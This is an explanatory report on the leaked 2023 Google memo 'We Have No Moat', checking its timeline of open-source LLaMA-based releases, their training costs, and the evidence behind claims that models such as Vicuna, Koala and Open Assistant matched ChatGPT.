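# The open-source timeline in Google's leaked "We Have No Moat" memo

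## What was the "We Have No Moat" memo, and what did its timeline say?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo from spring 2023 about competition in artificial intelligence. Its author, the software engineer Luke Sernau, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could keep its lead in large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text. He saw a threat from "open source" work by students, hobbyists and small companies, who were improving LLaMA, a model that had leaked from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The memo ends with "The Timeline", a dated list of eleven events from 24 February to 15 April 2023.

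The memo's title borrows the term "moat" from the investor Warren Buffett, who uses it to mean a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) lists patents, a well-known brand, the lower costs that come with size, and a high cost of entry as examples. Sernau wrote mostly about the cost of entry, which he thought had collapsed.

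### How the memo came out

Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, according to *‘We have no secret sauce’* by the Bloomberg reporters Love, Metz and Alba (2023). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that an anonymous person had shared the document on a public server of the chat platform Discord and had let them republish it. They said they had verified that it was genuine and had changed only the formatting and some links to internal pages. They added that the memo was one employee's opinion, not the company's, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. Google's spokesperson did not comment to Bloomberg on the content, and Sernau did not reply.

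Patel and Ahmad described the author only as a researcher within Google; Love and colleagues named him as Luke Sernau the next day. According to Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023), his LinkedIn page listed him as a senior software engineer at Google since March 2019. An unnamed chief executive complained to Latent Space, which made a podcast episode about the leak (*No Moat*), that Sernau did not seem to work in the AI parts of Google. A year later, a Luke Sernau at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was the first author of *All Random Features Representations are Equivalent* (Sernau, Bonacina and Saurous, 2024), a mathematical paper on methods that can speed up language models. This does not settle what he was working on in spring 2023. His role probably matters little, because the memo rests on public releases that anyone could look up. On the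 day of the leak, the programmer Simon Willison thought the analysis would stand even if the document turned out to be a fake (*Leaked Google document*, 2023).

The memo's dates are not quite consistent. Sernau wrote in the body that "barely a month" had passed since LLaMA leaked at the beginning of March, which fits a posting in early April. But the last entry in the timeline is for 15 April, and it includes a score, 48.3% against 51.7%, from Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), *OpenAssistant Conversations*, first released on 14 April. Sernau or somebody else at Google probably added to the timeline after the first posting and left the body unchanged. This is an inference, since neither SemiAnalysis nor Bloomberg mentioned an update, and the reported posting date could instead be too early.

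### What leaked, and what people did with it

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence allows. ChatGPT is a closed model, which people can use only through its maker's service. LLaMA was initially between the two, because Meta gave its weights only to researchers who applied for them.

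Producing such weights starts with pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's model, described four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, pretrained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens. The largest took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors, or about a million processor-hours. The 13-billion version outscored GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks, and it could run on a single graphics processor. That combination of quality and small size made the leak important. Other open-weight models already existed, but Willison recalled on the Latent Space episode that nobody had taken them for rivals to ChatGPT.

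Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Turning it into an assistant requires fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training on a smaller dataset. When the dataset consists of requests paired with good answers, the process is called instruction tuning. Willison said it needs tens of thousands of examples, compared with the trillion or more tokens used in pretraining.

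Commercial chatbots had usually gone through a further process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In the standard method, as Kilcher and colleagues described it, people write sample answers and developers fine-tune the model on them. People then rank several of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The human work is the expensive part, and companies often keep the resulting data to themselves. Open Assistant, the volunteer project behind the paper, needed more than 13,500 contributors to build a public equivalent.

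Developers can avoid most of that expense through imitation training, which means fine-tuning their model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues observed that most public instruction datasets of the time came from querying language models. According to Sernau, Vicuna's developers, whose model appears in the timeline, used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the site ShareGPT. Some of the outsiders' progress therefore depended on a closed model's answers as well as on Meta's pretraining.

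### Low-rank adaptation

Sernau singled out one technique that he thought Google was neglecting. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), *LoRA*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction beside it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For an input $x$, the output becomes

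$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The number $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can act in. Hu and colleagues bet that adapting a model to a new task needs very few. They start $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so that the correction is zero at first and training begins from exactly the original model.

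In the smallest LLaMA model, many of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so each has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers per matrix, 256 times fewer. Applied to two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, LoRA trains about 4.2 million numbers, compared with the model's 6.7 billion weights, and produces a file of about 8 megabytes. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

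Ratios like these describe the size of the update. The memory and time needed for training fall by much less, because the computer still has to hold the frozen weights and run every training example through them. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mainly because the training software no longer had to keep extra running figures for each frozen weight, and it made training about 25% faster. Sernau wrote that LoRA allows fine-tuning "at a fraction of the cost and time". LoRA does account for much of the saving in memory, but the saving in time must owe more to the small models and datasets people were using.

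Two other properties mattered more to his argument. A LoRA file contains only the correction and none of Meta's weights, so people could share it separately, and Sernau took this to mean that Meta's licence didn't apply to it. He also called corrections "stackable" because they can be added together. A developer can merge one into the weights for following instructions, then train another on top for dialogue or reasoning. The sum of two rank-8 corrections can have rank 16, and with enough corrections the total change need not be low-rank at all. The algebra is right, but it shows only that improvements can accumulate, and a later correction may still damage what an earlier one achieved. Hu and colleagues recommended a different use, swapping one correction for another when the task changes.

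Stacking also ties everyone to one base model because, as Willison pointed out, retraining a model from scratch invalidates the LoRA work already done on it. Sernau saw this as a reason not to retrain, but a much better base model could equally lead people to abandon the whole stack.

### Quantization

LoRA made models cheaper to adapt. To run them on ordinary computers, people turned to quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers normally release models with 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits comfortably in a laptop's memory. When the weights don't fit, the computer has to keep fetching them from storage. Sernau said this was why an early attempt to run a model on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, was too slow to be practical.

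Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of the sixteen levels on that scale. The scales take up some space, and a few parts of the model usually stay at higher precision. *Domain-Specific Pretraining* lists the file sizes for a medical model called Apollo-7B: a little under 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, 9.2 at 8 bits, and 5.1 or 5.4 at 4 bits, depending on the variant.

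The saving is therefore closer to threefold than fourfold. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) found savings of 3.1 to 3.2 times in tests on newer models of a different design.

Rounding also loses information. According to research summarized in *QTALE* (2026), the loss at 4 bits can be insignificant with careful calibration. But *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models* (2024) warns that below 4 bits, small models are often too imprecise to rely on. In *L4Q* (2024), 4-bit versions of the original LLaMA models also ran 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as the 16-bit ones. These results come from later methods, so they don't show how much quality the first 4-bit LLaMA lost in March 2023.

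### The argument

Sernau's argument starts with the leak of a capable base model's weights. Meta had already paid for the expensive stage of training, so the barrier to experimenting fell to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He estimated that a LoRA update cost about $100 and took under a day to train. Many people could therefore try ideas at once, and the good ones would last because others could build on them. A laboratory that trains a giant model from scratch discards both the old pretraining and every improvement added to it. Sernau concluded that fast work on small models would in time outweigh the advantage of size, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

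He cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, as a precedent. It had attracted a large number of contributors, many of them using LoRA, and in his view had made OpenAI's DALL-E increasingly irrelevant. He conceded that whether language models would go the same way "remains to be seen", but elsewhere in the memo he predicted that open source would eclipse OpenAI unless the company changed course. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and work with outside contributors, as Meta was doing by accident. He did not think this would give up much control, since anyone who wanted a model for forbidden purposes could already get a free one.

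The memo's argument is weakest in the step from cheap fine-tuning to lasting leadership. That step works only if fine-tuning can make up for what a bigger or better pretraining run provides, which Sernau asserted more than he showed. Nearly all the models in his timeline started from LLaMA, so they showed what people could do with a good base model after somebody else had paid for it.

Critics raised other objections within a day or so. The podcast Latent Space quoted Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as saying that "Closed models will always outperform open models" because a closed company can build on whatever the open ones achieve. This is a serious problem for Sernau's argument. He was urging Google to adopt LoRA, but a technique that anyone can use is also available to the company with the most processors. He would presumably have answered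 that Google could not match the number of people experimenting outside it. The podcast's hosts suggested other moats, which could protect Google's business even if Sernau was right about the models. Alessio Fanelli thought the moat might be having enough processors to serve a model to large numbers of users, even if the best model were free. His co-host, known as swyx, pointed to the email, calendars and documents that Google already held.

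### The timeline

The timeline is the evidence for the factual half of this argument, that improvements were coming quickly and cheaply and were building on one another. Its eleven entries span 50 days. To emphasize the speed, Sernau also included a chart from the Vicuna announcement and, as Willison noticed, added labels marking the models as one or two weeks apart. Several entries record the removal of an obstacle: first the lack of weights, then the need for expensive hardware, and by the end the dependence on Meta's model and on private preference data.

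The timeline, as Patel and Ahmad published it, begins with Meta launching LLaMA on 24 February. The weights leak on 3 March. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko gets the model running on a Raspberry Pi. On 13 March, Stanford releases Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, which Eric Wang's alpaca-lora project reproduces with LoRA on a single consumer graphics card. Georgi Gerganov runs a 4-bit LLaMA on a MacBook's CPU on 18 March. A group of universities releases Vicuna on 19 March, and Nomic releases GPT4All, both a model and a collection of other people's models, on 25 March. On 28 March, the chip company Cerebras releases models trained from scratch on the GPT-3 design, and LLaMA-Adapter adds instruction tuning and image handling in an hour of training. Berkeley launches Koala, a dialogue model that human judges compare with ChatGPT, on 3 April. In the last entry, on 15 April, Open Assistant releases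 a model and a public dataset for RLHF.

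## Did the releases happen when, and at the prices, the timeline says?

Five of Sernau's eleven dates are right to within a day, and three are wrong. He dated llama.cpp, the program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook, eight days too late, and he dated Vicuna and GPT4All earlier than their actual release.

| Event | Sernau's date | Documented date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta launches LLaMA | 24 February | 24 February | Right |
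| The weights leak | 3 March | 2 or 3 March | Right to within a day |
| LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi | 12 March | 12 March | Right, but it came after llama.cpp |
| Stanford announces Alpaca | 13 March | 13 March | Right, but without the weights |
| llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a MacBook | 18 March | 10 March | Eight days late |
| Vicuna | 19 March | 30 March | Eleven days early |
| GPT4All | 25 March | 26 March at the earliest | Too early |
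| Cerebras's GPT-3-style models | 28 March | – | Unverified |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 28 March | – | Unverified |
| Koala | 3 April | By 18 April | Plausible |
| Open Assistant | 15 April | 14 April (paper) | Right to within a day |

Koala's entry is only "plausible" because the dated copy of its announcement, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), is an 18 April reprint of an earlier post on Berkeley's AI research blog.

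### The leak and the first home computers

Accounts of the leak differ by a day. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called llamanon posted file-sharing links to the smallest and largest LLaMA models on the forum 4chan at about 9:45 pm Indian time on a Thursday. That must have been 2 March, the only Thursday between the launch and the first press coverage. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* both gave 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still 2 March in Europe and America when llamanon posted. Perhaps the reporters counted from when the links spread beyond 4chan. Sernau's "within a week" is correct for either date.

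He was less accurate about the reaction when he wrote that the community "immediately understood the significance" of the model. shawwn (2023), an independent researcher who had helped spread the weights, told The Verge on 6 March that for several days the consensus on Twitter had been that LLaMA was bad. shawwn blamed Meta's sample code, which had poor default settings and nothing to discourage repetition, so the model kept repeating text. With better settings, shawwn found it close to GPT-3.

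Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, published llama.cpp on 10 March. The project's page from that night, *llama.cpp* (2023), gives its goal as running LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. The sample run used only the CPU and took 55 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop the same night and the 13-billion one the next morning.

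Sernau dated this step to 18 March and called it the first solution without a graphics processor that was "fast enough to be practical". Gerganov's warnings on 10 March give some support for a later date. He said that he had written the program in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly, and that the text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. But an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* reported that the program was running on a MacBook Air at "a reasonable rate of speed" by about 13 March. It also may not have been the first, because Analytics India Magazine reported that, soon after the leak, somebody had got several words a second out of a desktop CPU.

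The correct date also reverses cause and effect. Sernau wrote that Artem Andreenko's Raspberry Pi run on 12 March "sets the stage for an onslaught of minification efforts", meaning efforts to shrink the model. Andreenko, who posts as miolini, reported the run on llama.cpp's discussion pages. His log in *Raspberry Pi 4 4GB* (miolini, 2023) lists the 4-bit file that Gerganov's program produces, so the model could run on a Pi because somebody had already shrunk it.

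Sernau was right that the Pi was slow because it had too little memory. It had 4 gigabytes, about the size of the model, and took ten seconds per token. Two days later, another user in the same discussion got about one token per second from a Pi with 8 gigabytes.

Phones were slow at first too. Near the start of the memo, Sernau wrote that people were running models on Google's Pixel 6 at 5 tokens a second. Willison recorded a run on that phone on 13 March that took 26 seconds per token, which is 130 times slower. Other early reports were faster. A user in Andreenko's discussion reported 1.2 tokens a second on a Samsung S22 Ultra, and *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* (2023), a post from the same month, gives 1 token a second on the older Pixel 5. Speeds were improving quickly, so 5 tokens a second by April is possible, but it is unclear where Sernau got the figure.

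### The chatbots

Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March, and Willison (2023) wrote about it the same day in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues released their training data, recipe and an online demo, but not the weights. They said in *Alpaca* that they had asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. Sernau's entry mentions "the actual weights", as though Stanford had released them. The team later closed the demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Outsiders who wanted an Alpaca therefore had to train one, which makes Eric Wang's alpaca-lora even more important than Sernau suggested.

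The memo itself contains the right date for Vicuna, 30 March. Sernau took his chart from the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), by LMSYS, the university group that built the model, and the web address printed with the chart includes that date. His date of 19 March probably comes from the code. A software index records that the repository for LMSYS's *FastChat* (2023), which holds Vicuna's code, was created at 00:18 UTC on 19 March. The model's weights were not yet public then, because an early copy of the *FastChat* project page, which already links to the finished announcement, still describes their release as a plan. Sernau wrote that Vicuna came out "the next day" after the MacBook run, but the gap was 20 days.

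GPT4All cannot have come out on 25 March. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) report in *GPT4All* that they collected training examples from an OpenAI model until 26 March, and that the final training run took about eight hours. Sernau valued GPT4All mainly for gathering other people's models in one place, "including Vicuna", but LMSYS had not yet announced Vicuna. According to the Nomic team, GPT4All began as a single model. The team turned to distributing other developers' models around the time of a later version, Snoozy. Snoozy's training data included material from Dolly, a model that Databricks released on 12 April. Sernau may have been describing what the project was becoming as he wrote, rather than what it was at launch.

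The two releases of 28 March matter mostly because he concluded from one of them that the community was "no longer dependent on LLaMA". He reported that Cerebras had trained models from scratch on the GPT-3 design and had beaten earlier GPT-3 imitations by a wide margin. That performance claim remains unverified, but his conclusion is doubtful even if the claim is true. Developers already had an alternative in GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with a licence that allowed commercial use, but they lacked one as good as LLaMA. Nomic built a version of GPT4All on GPT-J, then went back to LLaMA for Snoozy because LLaMA was the better base model.

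Cerebras's training method gives a reason to doubt that its models filled the gap. Sernau praised the company for following Chinchilla, DeepMind's research on how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Its usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-weight model. Meta trained its LLaMA model of that size on about a trillion. Stopping earlier makes the best use of a training budget, but people who download a free model would rather have one of the same size that was trained for longer.

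LLaMA-Adapter still depended on Meta, because it adds a small trained component to LLaMA itself. According to Sernau, it trained 1.2 million parameters in an hour. That is less than a third of the number a typical LoRA trains for the smallest LLaMA, but we can't calculate the cost without knowing how many processors were used. He also credited it with a record on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, some of which rely on images. That claim is also unverified.

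### Whether LoRA escaped Meta's licence

Sernau thought LoRA updates were "independent of the original license from Meta", but Taori and colleagues took a stricter view of Alpaca. They wrote that LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, "so we necessarily inherit this decision". The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA's own weights. A copy of Alpaca would therefore have contained an altered copy of Meta's work, whereas a LoRA file does not contain one.

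GPT4All is a better test, because it was a LoRA model and Nomic did publish it. Anand and colleagues still found that LLaMA's research-only licence "severely limited" what people could do with GPT4All, when their users badly wanted a model for commercial work. A LoRA file is useless without its base model, so a company that may not use LLaMA can't use a LoRA file made for it, even if the file is freely available. Nomic tried GPT-J for this reason.

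OpenAI's terms were a separate obstacle that LoRA did not remove. They prohibited customers from using its models to develop competing ones, and Taori and colleagues gave this as another reason to keep Alpaca out of commercial use. Sernau thought Vicuna's developers had got around the terms by using ShareGPT. LMSYS was more cautious and listed OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's licence and ShareGPT's privacy practices as limits on its demo.

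Sernau was more convincing when he argued that licences constrain individuals less than companies, since nobody was likely to prosecute a hobbyist. That helps explain why so many people experimented, but it gives less support to his warning that free models would take Google's customers, because a business needs a model it can legally use.

### What the prices cover

Sernau gave training costs of $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for GPT4All and Koala. These match what the developers reported, but they cover only each model's final training run, in two cases on discounted machines. The memo omits Stanford's well-known figure of $600 for Alpaca; Sernau wrote only that papers described spending "a few hundred dollars".

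| Model | Sernau's price | Final training run | Computing cost of that run | Other reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 3 hours on 8 A100s | Under $100 | Under $500 for OpenAI outputs |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | $300 | 1 day on 8 A100s | About $300 discounted, $1,000 otherwise | None |
| GPT4All | $100 | 8 hours on 8 A100s | About $100 | About $800 of computing during development, $500 in OpenAI fees |
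| Koala, 13 billion | $100 | 6 hours on 8 A100s | Under $100, discounted | None |

Most of Alpaca's cost was data. Taori and colleagues started with 175 examples written by people and paid OpenAI to have one of its models generate 52,000 more. LMSYS avoided this expense by taking about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which Koala's developers also used. Both projects' prices are low partly because someone else had already paid for the answers in those conversations.

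The discount came from using spot or "preemptible" machines, which are spare cloud capacity that the provider can take back at any time. LMSYS used software that restarted the job automatically after an interruption, which cut the cost of the 13-billion Vicuna from around $1,000 to $300. The saving is real, and others could copy it if spare machines are available.

Anand and colleagues spent about $1,300 on computing and OpenAI fees to develop GPT4All. Sernau's figure of $100 covers only training the model again with the finished method and data. That is arguably the relevant figure for Sernau's argument about people building on each other's work, since Nomic published its data and code. A team with a new idea should expect to spend closer to $1,300.

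All four teams in the table also used servers with eight A100s, processors that Willison priced at $8,000 or more each. People could rent such a server for an evening, so the hardware wasn't a major barrier, but it was far more powerful than Sernau's "beefy laptop". The closest match to that laptop in the timeline is alpaca-lora, which used a single consumer graphics card.

Pretraining is by far the largest cost missing from these prices. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 3 hours on 8 processors, or 24 processor-hours. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it was built on took 82,000 processor-hours, according to LMSYS, about 3,400 times as many. An A100 cost around $2 an hour in March 2023, according to shawwn, while Stanford's upper limit of $100 for Alpaca's fine-tuning works out at about $4 an hour. At those rates, pretraining the smallest LLaMA would have cost roughly $160,000 to $330,000.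 The 13-billion-parameter model used for Vicuna and Koala took 135,000 processor-hours, or $270,000 to $540,000. The largest LLaMA took about a million processor-hours, or $2 million to $4 million.

These are rental prices for one successful run of each model. They exclude staff and failed experiments, so Meta presumably spent more in total. $100 could still be the right price for someone who already had the weights, but replacing those weights if Meta stopped supplying them would cost about as much as these runs. A well-funded start-up could afford that for the smaller models, but a hobbyist could not.

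### The pace of events

The wrong dates make some progress look slower than it was and some look faster. LLaMA ran at a usable speed on a laptop about a week after the leak, but by Sernau's dates this took 15 days. The first runs on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and a Pixel 6, along with the announcement of Alpaca, all came within four days, from 10 to 13 March, which is a faster pace than any in the memo.

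The chatbots came out more slowly than the memo's timeline shows. It dates Vicuna six days after Alpaca, but the real gap was 17 days, the same as between LLaMA's launch and Alpaca. The gaps of one or two weeks marked on the memo's chart are also too short.

With the dates corrected, the list has no events after 13 March until at least 26 March. GPT4All, the two releases of 28 March, Vicuna and Koala then arrive within about nine days, if Sernau's unconfirmed dates are right. He wrote of "just days between major developments", which fits the events on either side of the gap but not the gap itself, which lasted nearly two weeks. The gap is easy to explain, since running a leaked model on a new device took one programmer an evening or two, while the teams behind Vicuna and GPT4All, who both worked from Alpaca's example, had to collect data, train a model and test it. Even so, a university group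 improved on Alpaca in under three weeks. The corrections don't change the overall span of 50 days, because all three wrong dates fall in the middle of the list.

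## Were the cheap models as good as ChatGPT and Bard?

In short conversations, people often liked the cheap chatbots' answers about as much as ChatGPT's. On factual knowledge, coding and mathematics, the cheap models were far behind, and fine-tuning had barely helped. Sernau saw a much smaller gap. In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, he wrote that the best models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". In three of the timeline's headings, he also claimed that Vicuna had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, that people couldn't tell Koala from ChatGPT, and that Open Assistant had achieved RLHF "at ChatGPT Levels". The models' own developers ran the tests behind all three claims.

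### Alpaca and Vicuna

Sernau did not claim parity for Alpaca, but its developers nearly did. Taori and colleagues compared it with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had generated its training examples. The team's five student authors judged pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

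Geng and colleagues, who released Koala, pointed out that the test requests also resembled Alpaca's training data. Their raters found Koala and Alpaca comparable on those requests. On real queries that people had posted online, the raters judged Koala at least as good as Alpaca 70% of the time, although those queries were closer to Koala's training data. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

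To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to write 80 questions and score the answers out of 10. Vicuna totalled 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of ChatGPT's score, and 655.5 to Bard's 664 in a separate comparison. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Sernau called the method "suspect" and put "parity" in quotation marks, but he placed the resulting chart near the top of his memo.

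Vicuna's score of 92% of ChatGPT's total makes the two models seem closer than they were. LLaMA's base model, which often failed to follow instructions, scored 74% of Vicuna's total. GPT-4 scored the answers of two models side by side, and Vicuna's total depended on which model it was paired with. It scored 704 beside Alpaca and 638 beside ChatGPT, a 66-point difference that is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

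The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's verdicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, repeated the comparison on the same 80 questions and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions when the order was switched, despite LMSYS's instruction not to let the order affect its judgment. But Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions in either order. So GPT-4 could identify a clearly better chatbot but could not settle a close match. The result supports Sernau's more modest remark that Vicuna was "materially better than earlier variants".

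LMSYS's researchers later studied their own method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They counted a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer in both orders. GPT-4 then agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Before correcting for order, Wang and colleagues found much lower agreement, 52.7%, probably in part because Vicuna and ChatGPT were closely matched. GPT-4 was also a poor judge of mathematics, and with the standard instructions it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials.

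Newer models are better judges, but position bias remains a problem. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the order of information barely affects models that reason at length before answering, but still strongly affects small models. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

### Koala and Open Assistant

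Geng and colleagues paid about 100 crowd workers to compare Koala's answers with ChatGPT's on 180 real queries, without telling them which model had produced which answer. The workers could rate the two answers as equal. The team had removed coding queries because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers, so the test left out an area where ChatGPT was far ahead.

Sernau correctly reported that people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. But that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, Koala could reach 51% by winning only 31% of all comparisons, while ChatGPT won 49%. Sernau did say that ChatGPT kept "a slight edge".

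Even an exact draw would not support his heading, "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT", because people can tell two answers apart and still like them equally. To test the heading, the team would have had to ask the workers which answer came from ChatGPT.

He was also only partly right that Koala used "freely available data". Anyone could download the data, but much of it came from closed models. It included about 30,000 ShareGPT examples, Alpaca's OpenAI-generated training data, and 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues also trained a version on only the ShareGPT and HC3 data. It did slightly better than the main model, so adding twice as much data from other sources had not helped.

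The heading for Open Assistant is "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels", but the model that scored 48.3% to 51.7% had not completed RLHF. It was a version of Pythia-12B, an open-weight base model, that Kilcher and colleagues had fine-tuned on sample answers but not yet put through the later steps. The sample answers also included Alpaca's data, so this model too had learned partly from OpenAI's model. The team later released RLHF models, with mixed results. For a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, RLHF raised the score in a Vicuna-style ranking from 979 to 1,068 but lowered the score on a coding test from 20% to 15%.

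The near-draw with ChatGPT rests on about 5,900 votes, excluding ties, but only 22 prompts. The team recruited voters through social media and its own Discord server, so many were probably sympathetic to the project, although they didn't know which model wrote each answer.

The results for individual prompts are more informative than the total. ChatGPT refused or avoided the question on six prompts. For example, it would not explain how to build a bomb or guess whether Joe Biden or the podcaster Joe Rogan would win a street fight. Open Assistant won 82% of the votes on those six prompts and only 34% on the other sixteen. Users had good reason to dislike some of the refusals, but the votes on those six prompts reflect OpenAI's policies more than the models' abilities.

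Open Assistant did especially badly on the two coding prompts, with 30% and 11% of the votes. One user had asked why a short program for calculating factorials failed. ChatGPT correctly explained that it would run forever on even numbers, while Open Assistant blamed the indentation. But voters did not always notice mistakes. ChatGPT correctly traced the word "barn" to an Old English word for "barley house", while Open Assistant invented an origin and still won 28% of the votes.

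In the October 2023 revision of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues left this study out of the main text and reported benchmark scores instead. On HumanEval, which tests whether the programs a model writes work, a later Pythia-12B version scored 10% and ChatGPT scored 72%. A model based on the larger Falcon-40B beat ChatGPT in the Vicuna-style ranking, by 1,192 to 1,110, but scored only 9% on HumanEval.

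### What fine-tuning changed

Benchmarks can also show how each chatbot compares with its base model. Anand and colleagues ran many of the models of the time through seven reasoning tests covering common sense, reading and school science. The table gives their average scores.

| Chatbot | Base model | Base model's score | Chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA, 7 billion | 61.0 | 62.5 |
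| GPT4All | LLaMA, 7 billion | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA, 13 billion | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Koala | LLaMA, 13 billion | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Open Assistant | Pythia, 12 billion | 58.9 | 61.0 |

None of the averages changed by much more than two points. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.7, which was 12.7 points ahead of LLaMA and 12.6 ahead of Vicuna, the model LMSYS made from LLaMA.

These tests don't measure most of what makes a chatbot useful. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and Vicuna both correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a clear list covering interest rates, inflation and employment, which most people would find far more helpful. A benchmark that marks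 only the first answer would score the two models equally.

But Vicuna's list contains a mistake that Zheng and colleagues did not mention. According to the list, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but buying bonds normally pushes them down. GPT-4, acting as the judge, described the answer as "relevant and accurate".

### The imitation study

Koala's developers had suspected a problem of this kind, warning in their announcement that small models might pick up the confident style of larger ones before becoming as accurate. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined the problem in detail that May, the month the memo leaked. All seven Koala developers were among its eight authors. The paper cites the memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage.

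The team fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on ChatGPT's outputs. Most of the data resembled Koala's, with about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The team varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to compare the benefit of more imitation data with that of a bigger base model.

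About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, which again included no coding. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings.

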